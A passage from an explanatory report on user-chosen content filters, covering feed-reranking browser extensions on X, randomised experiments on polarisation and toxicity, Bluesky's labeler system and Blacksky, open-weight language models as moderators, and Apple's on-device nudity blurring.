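2. The replacement checks the address of each request and leaves everything alone except requests for the feed.
3. When the feed data arrives, the replacement holds it back and passes the posts to a scoring program, which can be part of the extension or run on a server.
4. The program scores each post, then moves, removes, edits or adds posts.
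5. The extension hands the changed data to the page, which displays it as if it had come straight from X.

Google's Manifest V3 doesn't prevent this, because the extension changes a function inside the page instead of having Chrome pause a request. The reader doesn't see the original order, and X's own buttons keep working. The main drawback is that developers have to work out how the platform formats its data.

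The order of posts alone affects which ones people want to read. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, with the same ten posts in different positions, and asked which ones they wanted to read more about. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%. If 30% of people would have picked the post at the top, about 20% would pick it lower down. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choice.

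An extension can easily move a post down. It removes the post from the data, counts posts as the reader scrolls, and puts it back at the chosen place, perhaps 100 positions later. Moving a post up is harder because the extension has only the posts that the platform sent. It can request several batches at once, as though the reader had already scrolled a long way, and move the best posts forward. But the platform's ranking system also picked these posts, so if it favours posts that provoke a reaction, there may be few calm ones to promote.

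Any other post has to come from outside the feed, and Piccardi and colleagues discuss three sources. Researchers can write posts themselves, but then the like and reply buttons have to work convincingly. They can collect posts from a list of public accounts, though access to the data may be expensive. Or they can copy posts from other participants' feeds, which could show a stranger something private.

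The scoring also has to be fast, since the page can't display anything until it finishes. Earlier research cited in the guide suggests that people tolerate a wait of about two seconds, think less of a site after four, and often give up at around ten. DIY-MOD took 5 to 15 seconds to show its first batch, which is too slow by most of these standards. The wait matters mainly when the feed first opens, because X fetches later batches while the person is still reading. In an experiment, the control group must wait as long as the people who get the new ranking. Otherwise a slow feed might drive people away, and the researchers would mistake this for an effect of the ranking.

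### Less partisan hostility on X

The same team used the method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign to test whether hostile political posts cause affective polarisation, the dislike of the other party's supporters as opposed to disagreement with their policies. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

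*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how hostile posts were identified. A classifier first picked out political posts, and a large language model then checked each one for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and general distrust of people. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Before the intervention, about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile by this standard, and these made up 10.6% of all the posts they saw.

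The study lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension only monitored feeds for the first three days, then changed some participants' feeds for the next seven. There were two parallel experiments, each with a control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

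In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended the study 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The team estimates that a change of this size matches roughly three years of rising partisan dislike in the United States.

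The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the reported figure. The stronger evidence is that opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of about the same size. Questions that the extension placed in the feed gave similar results. When people saw less hostility, they also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by nearly 4. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

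About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not changed their experience of X, so few can have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything", because doing so might have raised concerns about censorship.

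The sample was far from typical, though. It consisted of Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser during an election summer, and the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. They took the final measurement one day after the intervention ended, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that followed almost immediately. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people passed through a browser extension, which randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms. Three of the algorithms won a competition judged by academics. The researchers chose the other two, which used new classifiers in Google Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw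 helped fund that part of the work.

When a feed opened, the extension collected up to 50 posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server returned the result after exactly half a second for everyone, including the control group. Advertisements and pictures without text stayed where they were.

The two Perspective algorithms only changed the order of posts and comments. The first ranked them by *B*, the average score for six "bridging" qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second used

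*B* − ½*P* − ½*T*,

where *P* is an average for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and *T* is an average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Take a heartfelt but furious post with *B* = 0.5, *P* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.4, and a polite, rather dull one with *B* = 0.3 and 0.1 for each of the others. The first algorithm puts the furious post on top. Under the second, the furious post scores 0 and the dull one 0.2, so their order is reversed. On average, each algorithm moved a post by 30% of the length of the batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

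The competition winners added posts from outside the user's feed, which the extension used by Piccardi's team had done only with posts from other participants. One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defied stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration. The last added stories from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics.

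| Algorithm | What it changed | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Order only | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Order only | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** |
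| Add News | Added posts | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 |

*Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level. A negative figure for experience means a worse one.*

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If 100 people in the control group lined up from least to most polarised, a change this small would move someone in the middle by about one place. On the thermometer, the gap between how people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

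The evidence for this small effect is fairly weak. The 1.5-degree change is significant only at the 10% level. The index result is significant at the 5% level, but it would not be after a strict correction for the ten primary outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. A small effect still seems more likely than none, because all five algorithms moved the index in the same direction and Piccardi's team had found an effect of similar size with a different classifier.

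It is also unclear which algorithm works best. Only two had significant effects individually, and the effect of the one that pushed toxic posts down was not statistically distinguishable from that of a simpler version.

The experiment found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much violence the other side would support. News knowledge did not improve either, even among people whose algorithm added news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

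People also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. They were asked whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been negatively affected by something, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News*. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that surprising political views can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Displacement fits *Challenging Stereotypes* better, because *Add News* removed nothing. The algorithm that combined bridging with less toxicity is the most promising of the five, because it reduced polarisation without a significant fall in reported experience.

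### Did the new rankings cost the platforms attention?

In the main results, the algorithms cut active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but increased it by about 19 on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site in the desktop browser, so the increase on X was about a tenth of their time there. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can become less polarising without necessarily reducing the attention users give the platform.

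These figures are labelled as covering all five algorithms, but they may cover only the two Perspective algorithms. The supplement gives a combined result for those two, and it matches the result for "all five" to within about a thousandth of a minute on every platform, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A simple average of the five separate results gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same directions as the reported ones, but the increase on X is much smaller, and *Diverse Approval* clearly reduced time there. Even so, none of the five reduced time on any platform by more than about half a minute per person per day.

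### Who stayed, and what their phones showed them

About 255,000 people began a screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 people (55% of installers) who kept it for a week. Of these, 5,700 answered the survey before the election and 3,739 answered the one in January. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or about $43 for each person in the sample.

Dropouts can bias an experiment's results if they differ between groups. If the most partisan people had found the new feeds irritating and left, for example, those who remained would have looked less polarised even if nobody had changed their mind. Early dropouts can't have had this effect, because the extension left everyone's feed in its original order for at least the first 14 days. After that, the treatment and control groups answered surveys at almost the same rate, and Stray and colleagues found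 no sign that different kinds of people had left each group.

The comparison is therefore probably fair, but it describes people willing to keep a research extension for months in return for about $10. Nearly half of the people who had agreed to install this extension soon dropped out, which is also a warning for makers of filters. Confusion about when participants would be paid may explain some of the losses.

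A second limitation is that browser extensions don't work inside phone apps. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, by their own estimate, so someone who barely qualified would still have seen the platform's normal feed 70% of the time. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect that the same change would have a larger effect if it also covered phones. They expect an even larger effect if a platform applied it to everyone, since politicians and journalists might then write calmer posts to reach more people. The experiment could not test this, because changing a few thousand people's feeds didn't give anyone else a reason to write differently.

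### Hiding toxic posts

Platforms seem to lose more when a filter removes toxic posts. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment with 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. A browser extension monitored everyone for two weeks, then for six weeks hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, chosen at random.

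The extension sent each text to the researchers' server, where an open-source classifier, Detoxify, estimated what share of people would call it toxic. The extension hid any text that scored above 0.3, typically within about 0.4 seconds. The classifier could recognise some insults that contained no rude words. For example, it gave "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63. The extension hid about 7% of the content and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

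| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements seen per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.5 (6%) | Not measured |

The missing advertisements would have earned the two companies about $440 over the six weeks. That sum is small, but it came from only a few hundred people, and Facebook has about three billion users. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day across 38 other websites that the researchers tracked, mostly other social media such as Reddit, so a platform that hides toxic posts may lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't hide them.

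In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think toxicity makes people curious. Someone may hate an insulting post and still want to see the replies, so the extra time they spend is poor evidence that they enjoy it.

These results support the suspicion, reported by Consumer Reports, that platforms have a financial reason to tolerate abuse. One of the researchers raises the same concern in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Roth thinks advertisers push the other way. Average ad prices on Twitter did fall from about $1.75 per thousand views in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, but they rose to $2.23 by 2024, so any punishment from advertisers over the platform's content was brief.

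An experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India found a much larger drop in use, but it changed far more than toxicity. In a randomised trial with 8 million users, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking algorithm with a random selection of posts. Exposure to hateful content fell by 27%, and use of the platform fell by 35%. A random feed is worse in many ways unrelated to hate, so a filter aimed only at hateful posts should reduce use much less.

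The 2022 experiment also suggests that seeing less abuse can make people less abusive. The posts and comments that participants wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. The Nextdoor trials found no such effect. They were more than a hundred times larger, which makes their result more reliable for Nextdoor, but offensive posts were so rare there that even a very effective filter removed little from each person's feed. Filters may change how people write only where abuse is a regular part of what they read.

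The best evidence so far is against Imbue's claim that hiding posts retrains the platform's own algorithm. The experiment comes close to testing this claim, because the researchers' extension scored every post that the platforms delivered before it hid any. Over the six weeks, the average toxicity of the delivered posts was 0.064 in the group with hiding and 0.063 in the control group, so the platforms had not adapted. However, X may have changed its ranking system in the years since, and the system might respond more readily to a topic such as cryptocurrency than to toxicity.

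### A filter that made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. The experiment included 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people whose extension hid toxic posts than in the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Other participants had an extension that hid the same proportion of posts at random. Their mental health did not change, so the harm seems to come from losing the toxic posts in particular.

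The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A friend's furious post is unpleasant, but readers also learn from it what the friend cares about and what everyone is arguing about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds came mostly from peers rather than celebrities and organisations. It was close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, where people connect more through topics than friendships.

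This is a surprising result from a fairly small sample, and other experiments don't clearly support it. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being, even with the algorithm that pushed toxic posts down. Piccardi's participants felt less angry and sad while reading a calmer feed. But both interventions moved hostile posts further down the feed, where people could still find them, so the results may be compatible. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them.

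### The researchers chose the rules

None of these experiments tested a filter that participants had chosen. The researchers wrote the rules, and participants mostly didn't know what the extension was looking for. That was necessary to separate the effect of the posts from the effect of expectations, but it leaves uncertain whether the findings apply to tools like Bouncer. A journalist who hides a stranger's threats may feel relieved, while an experimental subject who doesn't know that anything is missing may feel cut off. People who choose a filter can also loosen it or switch it off. One tool that Chan and colleagues cite lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

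The classification also happened on servers, not on participants' computers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge alone collected 196 million items that participants saw in their feeds. The participants had consented, but the people who wrote the posts generally had not.

Some of this work could move to the user's device. Piccardi and colleagues recommend this for privacy when the model is small enough to include in the extension. The toxicity experiment ran its classifier for all 742 people on eight machines with 4 GB of memory each, so an ordinary laptop could probably handle one person's feed. Scoring posts for eight political attitudes needs a language model. Bouncer can run one on a laptop, but nobody has shown that a model of that size would judge these attitudes well enough to reproduce the results on X.

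### Would people build their own echo chambers?

The experiments lend some support to the common objection that people will use user-side filters to shut out everyone who disagrees with them. When Piccardi's team added hostile posts that matched people's own politics, those people grew colder towards the other party within a week. Anyone could create a similar feed on purpose with a filter that hides the other party and keeps their own side's attacks on it. Kalra found that users with a random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, which suggests that some demand for hateful content comes from users and would persist if the algorithm changed. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarised, by about one degree on the thermometer. A filter that hid those outlets would remove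 this benefit.

The party mix of a feed may matter less than the objection assumes. Piccardi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which seeing more opposing views made people more polarised. They also cite a large 2020 experiment on Facebook in which seeing less from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation. How people write about the other party may matter more than which party they support.

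A filter against abuse may not favour the reader's own side. In the mental health experiment, most of the hidden toxic political posts with an identifiable affiliation came from the participant's own side. People mostly follow those they agree with, so a filter that removes insults will often remove their allies' insults. In the 2022 experiment, hiding toxic posts left the mix of topics almost unchanged. These results suggest that a "rage politics" filter won't automatically silence opponents, though it could still skew what readers see when one side of a debate is angrier.

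The objection is therefore strongest against filters that sort posts by party or opinion and much weaker against those that sort by hostility. A fair assessment would also compare the filtered feed with the platform's own feed, which is not a balanced selection of views.

It is still unknown what people would ask filters to remove. Researchers could find out by having several thousand volunteers write their own rules, which would show how many people want to avoid their political opponents and how many just want fewer hostile posts. If the filters were then switched on immediately for a random half of the volunteers and two months later for the rest, comparing the two groups during those two months would show whether either kind of filter changed how people felt about the other party.

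## Bluesky: labels from services that users choose

Bluesky lets users choose filters within the network itself, so they don't need a browser extension. It grew out of the Twitter project that cited Masnick's essay, and it had about 41 million users at the end of 2025. Since March 2024, anyone has been able to run a labeler, a service that attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts or accounts. Users subscribe to the labelers they want and decide what the app does with each label.

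### How a label reaches a reader

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that splits a social network into parts that different organisations can operate. A host stores each user's posts. A relay copies new posts from all hosts into one public stream. An AppView, which does the work of a conventional platform's main servers, indexes the stream and sends posts to the app on a user's phone. Labelers are separate services that read the stream or respond to users' reports.

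Suppose someone posts a close-up of a tarantula, and a labeler offers a "spider" label, like the example in AT Protocol's *Creating a Labeler*. The labeler examines the picture on its own server. Bluesky lets the labeler's operator choose the method, such as volunteers, an AI model or a vote among members. If the picture qualifies, the labeler publishes a record containing its identity, the address of the post, the word "spider" and the time. A cryptographic signature proves which labeler issued the record and that nobody has changed it. To withdraw the label, the labeler publishes a second record that cancels the first.

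The AppView collects the labels and checks the signatures. When the user opens the app, it sends a list of the user's labelers with its request for posts, and the AppView returns the posts with labels from those labelers attached. One request can cover up to 20 labelers, according to Suder (2025), a programmer who built a tool for looking up labels.

Finally, the app on the user's phone checks their setting for "spider". According to AT Protocol's developer guide *Labels*, "hide" removes the post from feeds, "warn" covers the picture until the user taps it, and "ignore" shows the post as usual. The labeler suggests a default, which the user can change.

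The phone therefore only applies the user's settings, while the labeler writes the rule and runs the classifier. Users choose labelers and how to respond to their labels, but they can't set a confidence threshold, because the protocol's technical specification, also titled *Labels*, advises against putting scores in labels. If a labeler's model gives a 60% probability that a picture shows a spider, the labeler has to either label the picture or leave it unlabeled. To serve both people with a severe phobia and people who just dislike spiders, it would need two labels, such as "spider" and "possible-spider".

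Posts on Bluesky are public, so a labeler sees nothing private by reading them. This mostly avoids Keller's problem of the cousin's photographs. A user's subscriptions are not public, but the host and the AppView can infer them, so subscribing to a spider labeler reveals a phobia to those two operators, though in less detail than the descriptions that DIY-MOD sends to its server.

### Who runs labelers, and who uses them

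*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) counted 307 active labelers in April 2025. By then outsiders had issued 34.5 million labels and Bluesky's own labelers 12.3 million. Subscriptions are private, but likes give a rough idea of how many people use outside labels. In Ecosyste.ms' March 2025 ranking, *Bluesky labelers*, the top entry was a novelty service that assigns people a character class from tabletop role-playing games. It had 30,771 likes, or about one for every 1,100 accounts. A labeler for AI-generated images was second.

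Blocklists are a simpler kind of shared filter, and their subscriptions are public. Anyone can make a list of accounts, and subscribers block everyone on it, including people added later. Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 lists, more than half of which had no subscribers. The 100 most popular lists accounted for 66% of subscribers and were created by 79 people, so a mistake by one of them can affect many users. If labelers are similarly concentrated, most users who stop relying on Bluesky's judgments will rely on those of a few other people.

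The blocklists also partly show what people would ask filters to remove. Six of the 15 most popular lists were political, with names such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", and had about 722,000 subscriptions between them. Four lists aimed at AI images, cryptocurrency and Nazi symbols had 230,000, and three aimed at spammers and accounts that copy other people's data had 216,000. Many people who use shared filters evidently want to avoid their political opponents. But only 2.5% of Bluesky's users subscribed to any blocklist, and these subscribers may be more political than the rest.

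Broad moderation services have struggled to survive. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) reported that the two biggest, including Aegis, closed in June 2024, three months after the system opened. Money is an obvious problem, as it was for the Internet Content Rating Association. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* program had $10,000 to give labelers in grants of $500, and was no longer accepting applications in 2025. Bryan Newbold, a Bluesky engineer, expects moderation services to be the hardest part of the network to sustain. Newbold's *AT Moderation Architecture* (2025) proposes that companies with commercial apps support them.

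Outside labelers were also limited to 50,000 labels a day in early 2025, a cap that did not apply to Bluesky's own service, according to *AT-Proto Label Services* (2025). Bluesky's users wrote an average of 3.9 million posts a day that year, so an outside labeler could mark only about 1.3% of them. That is plenty for labeling threats but too few to cover a broad topic such as politics.

A narrow labeler is easier to run. One named XBlock lets people hide screenshots. Another marks people who went to private schools. It includes those on scholarships because its creator thinks the later advantages are what matter. Some of the people it labelled were unhappy. Willison, in *private school labeler on bluesky*, sees opportunities for abuse but compares the labeler to a web page about the same people, since only subscribers see the labels. The comparison is fair, although a label, unlike a web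 page, appears next to a person's name every time they post. If someone ran a labeler to mark targets for harassment, the targets could not remove its labels from other people's apps, but the operator of an AppView could refuse to accept them.

### The moderation that users can't turn off

Bluesky's own labeler is built into its app. Users can't unsubscribe from it, but they can change the settings for many of its labels. For example, the app hides posts labelled "rude" by default, but users can choose to see them. Labels that begin with an exclamation mark, such as "!hide", are instructions to the app, and users can't override them.

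Bluesky has compulsory labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which apply to anyone connecting from those countries (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, 2026). They had applied only 115 labels in all. Turkey's labeler had hidden 25 accounts and six posts. *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* (2025) connects this system with the Turkish government's requests to take down accounts.

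People who object to Bluesky's labels can switch to another app. *Bluesky app fork with some witchin' additions*, a modified copy of the official app, has a setting to turn off all built-in labelers. But operators can also remove content before it reaches any app, as Newbold's account of the architecture shows.

| Who acts | What they can remove | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| App maker, through a compulsory labeler | Posts and accounts with a "takedown" label, in that app | Readers switch to another app |
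| AppView operator | A post or account, in every app that uses the AppView | Readers use an app with a different AppView |
| Relay operator | New posts from an account, or everything from one host | AppViews use a different relay |
| Host | A whole account, or a single image or video | The author moves to another host |

By mid-2025 a few people were using Bluesky without any of the company's infrastructure, according to *Bluesky Report*. This required a different host, relay, AppView and app. The company is still the largest host and the usual place to join, so its decisions affect most users, even though the protocol gives them alternatives.

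Bluesky's official moderation is slow to label some kinds of harmful posts and probably misses most harmful posts. Singh and colleagues studied the labels that it applied to about 10.6 million posts in 2025. Software labelled pornography after a median of 5.5 seconds, but moderators took 8.4 days to label a post as rude and 10.8 days to label one as a threat. In a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, the researchers agreed that 83.7% were harmful by Bluesky's definitions. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 27 harmful ones, and Bluesky had labelled six of these, or 22%. Because they found so few harmful posts, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

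Fixed thresholds explain some of the misses. Bluesky sends each image to Hive, an outside company whose classifier scores it in many categories. For example, Bluesky's published rules require a score of 0.96 for a self-harm label. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful images that the system had missed and found that 22 had scored at least 0.55 in a relevant category, but below the threshold. Someone recovering from self-harm might accept more false positives to have such images covered. Bluesky has the scores but can't offer that choice through a single yes-or-no label.

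### Blacksky: a community with its own moderation

A community can take over much of the system, as Blacksky has. Rudy Fraser started it as a feed for Black users. It then added a moderation service and has since written its own software for the whole protocol, according to the AT Protocol podcast *Off Protocol Episode 3*. Blacksky's app turns on its moderation by default. Blacksky advises members to report harassers privately to its moderators instead of calling them out in public, because harassers can find new targets in the replies.

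Blacksky became independent of Bluesky in stages. By about September 2025 it had its own app and relay, and a host with hundreds of accounts, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *This is what solidarity looks like*. But it still used Bluesky's AppView, identity directory and automated scanning for child abuse material, malware and spam, as the writer explained in a follow-up discussion. Scanning is particularly hard for a small organisation to replace, and even Bluesky buys much of it from outside companies.

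Blacksky can also reach a different decision from Bluesky about the same person. Bluesky found that the writer Sarah Kendzior had broken its rules, but Blacksky did not, so its app still shows her posts, according to *Aligning Profit and People*. Readers who disagree with Bluesky's decision can change apps and still follow everyone else on the network. If X made a decision they disagreed with, they would have to accept it or leave the network.

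Blacksky's "Banned from TV" tool goes beyond user-side filtering by stopping certain reported accounts from loading Blacksky's feeds. This makes it harder for harassers to find members, whereas a personal filter only hides harassers' posts from the member who uses it. Members' posts are still public, so a determined harasser can find them elsewhere.

In a comment on an article by New Public, Blacksky says its feeds and moderation service have well over two million users. The figure doesn't separate people who rely on the moderation from those who only read a feed. Community contributions pay for much of the work, including the relay. Blacksky may have lasted longer than Aegis because its moderation grew out of a feed that people already valued, which gave them a reason to support it. Blacksky is now building Acorn, a service that will let other communities run their own moderated spaces without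 learning how the protocol works.

### Harm to people who never see the post

The main objection to relying on user-chosen filters instead of having platforms remove posts is that a filter protects only the people who use it, while some posts hurt people who never see them.

Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case of content for which labels are not enough. The child is harmed again when an image circulates, and people who look for such images won't filter them out. Labels are also normally public, so a labeler that marked these images would be publishing a directory of them. Newbold explains that this is why hosts can delete an image without announcing it publicly. Bluesky compares uploads with databases of known abuse images and removes matches before users or moderators see them. According to its transparency report for 2025, its systems set aside 12,647 items that year for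 specialists to review, and it sent 5,238 reports to the US clearing house for such cases.

A label has the same defect when someone publishes a person's home address. It hides the address from subscribers but helps anyone else find it by searching for posts with that label. Hiding a threat from its target does not remove the danger, and other readers may make threats of their own.

Labelers can't stop people from organising harassment among themselves either, since the organisers won't subscribe to a labeler that hides their plans. Some Bluesky users made abusively named lists of accounts in order to target the people on them. In April 2025 the company began hiding such a list from everyone except its creator if a user had reported it and software had found toxic terms in its name or description. The creator can rename the list and appeal. The targets' own filters could not have hidden the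 lists from other users.

Blocking seems to do little to reduce a harasser's audience. Sokoto and colleagues tracked accounts for four weeks after many people had blocked them, and found that the accounts posted more and gained more likes and followers. Blocking may not have caused this growth, because a viral post attracts both blocks and followers, and an observational study can't fully separate the effects of blocking from those of going viral. But blocks affected only 0.82% of follow relationships across the network, because people mostly block accounts they never followed. The people most likely to act on a harasser's posts therefore still receive them.

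Users' blocks also miss many accounts that Bluesky removes. Of roughly 950,000 accounts that the company had taken down, 38.5% had not been blocked by anyone beforehand, either individually or through a list with subscribers.

Supporters of filtering can reply that it should replace central decisions only for lawful but unwanted content, such as nudity, rude remarks and AI-generated pictures. This would still move many decisions to users. Bluesky applied 14.2 million labels for adult or suggestive content in 2025, about 86% of all its labels, and removed fewer than 2,000 items of this kind. It labels the rest so that adults can decide for themselves.

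The reply is sound, but legality is an imperfect test. Publishing someone's address may be lawful, and a campaign of harassment may consist of hundreds of posts that are each legal. The law also varies by country, so a rule based on legality would let the Turkish government decide what its critics' readers can see. Roth's distinction works better. A filter can prevent harm that depends on the target seeing the post, but someone with power over the network has to act against other harm.

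Bluesky's designers never expected labels to handle all moderation. One goal Newbold lists is to keep some harmful material off all the company's infrastructure, even when it doesn't affect Bluesky's own users. Before the system opened, Fraser wrote that labelers can't remove content and don't replace central moderation. The slow labelling of threats is a reason to improve central moderation, though a filter could at least spare the target from reading abuse until moderators act.

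### Can a model on a home computer apply the same rules?

Users might not need a labeler for posts that are merely unwanted if their own computers could classify them. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-weight models with four proprietary ones from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model received a post and Bluesky's one-sentence definition of "rude", "intolerant" or "threat", and had to answer yes or no. None had special training for the task.

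The researchers collected 1.6 billion Bluesky posts in August 2025 and analysed 3,306 of them. They used only English text and excluded replies and posts with links, mentions or pictures. They used Bluesky's own labels as one reference judgment. More than 80% of these labels had appeared at least a day after the post, which suggested that people had applied them, and Bluesky has confirmed that moderators apply these three labels by hand. Two of the researchers also judged posts independently. For the main accuracy figures, a post counted as a violation only if Bluesky and both researchers judged it to be one, and as acceptable only if none of them did.

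| | Open-weight models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of violations caught) | 81–97% | 72–98% |
| Specificity (share of acceptable posts left alone) | 91–100% | 93–99% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, and no model was best in all three categories. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky on 84–91% of posts, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another (83–92%). Earlier research had found that open-weight models small enough to run on a home computer were poor at this or needed extra training.

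The type of error depended on the category. For rudeness, the models caught 95–98% of violations but also flagged 4–9% of acceptable posts. For intolerance and threats, they flagged at most 2% of acceptable posts, but most models missed noticeably more violations.

In the random sample that Singh and colleagues checked, only 17 of 1,000 posts fell into categories that Bluesky labels by hand. If all 17 were rude, a filter with 96% sensitivity and 95% specificity would hide 16 of them along with 49 acceptable posts, so only a quarter of the posts it hid would be rude. At 99.5% specificity, it would hide about five acceptable posts. The models' greater caution in labelling posts as threats would therefore suit a filter that hides posts, although missing a threat is more serious than missing an insult.

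The test was also easier than real moderation. It required all three human judgments to match, which removed the borderline posts that a filter is most likely to get wrong. It also left out replies, which matters even more, because replies made up 96% of the posts that Bluesky labelled rude in 2025 and 79% of those it labelled threats. Whether "you idiot" is an attack or a joke between friends often depends on the conversation. When Singh and colleagues read labelled posts without the surrounding thread, they agreed with only half of the "rude" labels. A useful filter would have to read the thread as well, and so process more text for each post.

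Some of the proprietary models' results partly reflect filtering by Microsoft, which hosted three of the models. Its filter blocked 255 posts in the threat test before GPT-5 could answer, and Chou and colleagues counted each block as a "yes". This was reasonable for their purpose, but a harassment filter that relied on the same service would often get a refusal instead of an answer. A model on the user's own computer avoids Microsoft's filter.

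Each of the three open-weight models fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, such as the Nvidia RTX 3090 that the researchers used, though they ran one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, on Amazon's servers. These are consumer cards, but they are made for gaming computers and have far more memory than most phones. The paper gives the size of another model, Qwen, as 30 billion parameters in the main text and 4 billion in a table. The difference matters for a filter that runs on the user's device, because at 4 bits per parameter the larger version needs about 15 GB of memory and the smaller one about 2 GB, which a recent phone can manage.

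Speed is also an obstacle, because these models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers had to cut them off at 10,000 tokens. At the 56 tokens per second that Google measured for Gemma 4 E2B on an iPhone, even 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 18 seconds per post. Newer small models may need less reasoning to reach the same accuracy. Anyone can write an app for Bluesky, so a developer could add such a model without working around the official app, as Imbue had to do on X.

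## Apple's and Google's on-device nudity detection, and the dispute over who controls a local classifier

Apple and Google make the operating systems that apps run on, so they can filter content without having to work around anyone else's app. Both companies have added classifiers that run on the phone, as in the strictest form of user-side filtering, and blur nudity in pictures before the person sees it. But software that inspects pictures on a phone can also be used to report the phone's owner to the authorities, and in 2021 Apple planned to build a system that would do this.

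### Apple's two filters

Apple says Sensitive Content Warning, the version for adults, is off until the user turns it on in the privacy settings. It checks for nudity and, since iOS 27, for gore and violence. It covers Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime calls and video messages, shared albums, contact card pictures, and photos the user picks to share in some other companies' apps. The gore detector doesn't work on live calls.

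If someone sends the user a nude photograph, the phone blurs it and offers to show it, block the sender or open a page of advice. The user can turn the filter off for particular apps. But Apple chose the categories, and its help page describes no way to add one or change the filter's strictness. Someone with Rex's problem, for example, could not set the filter to blur pictures of food.

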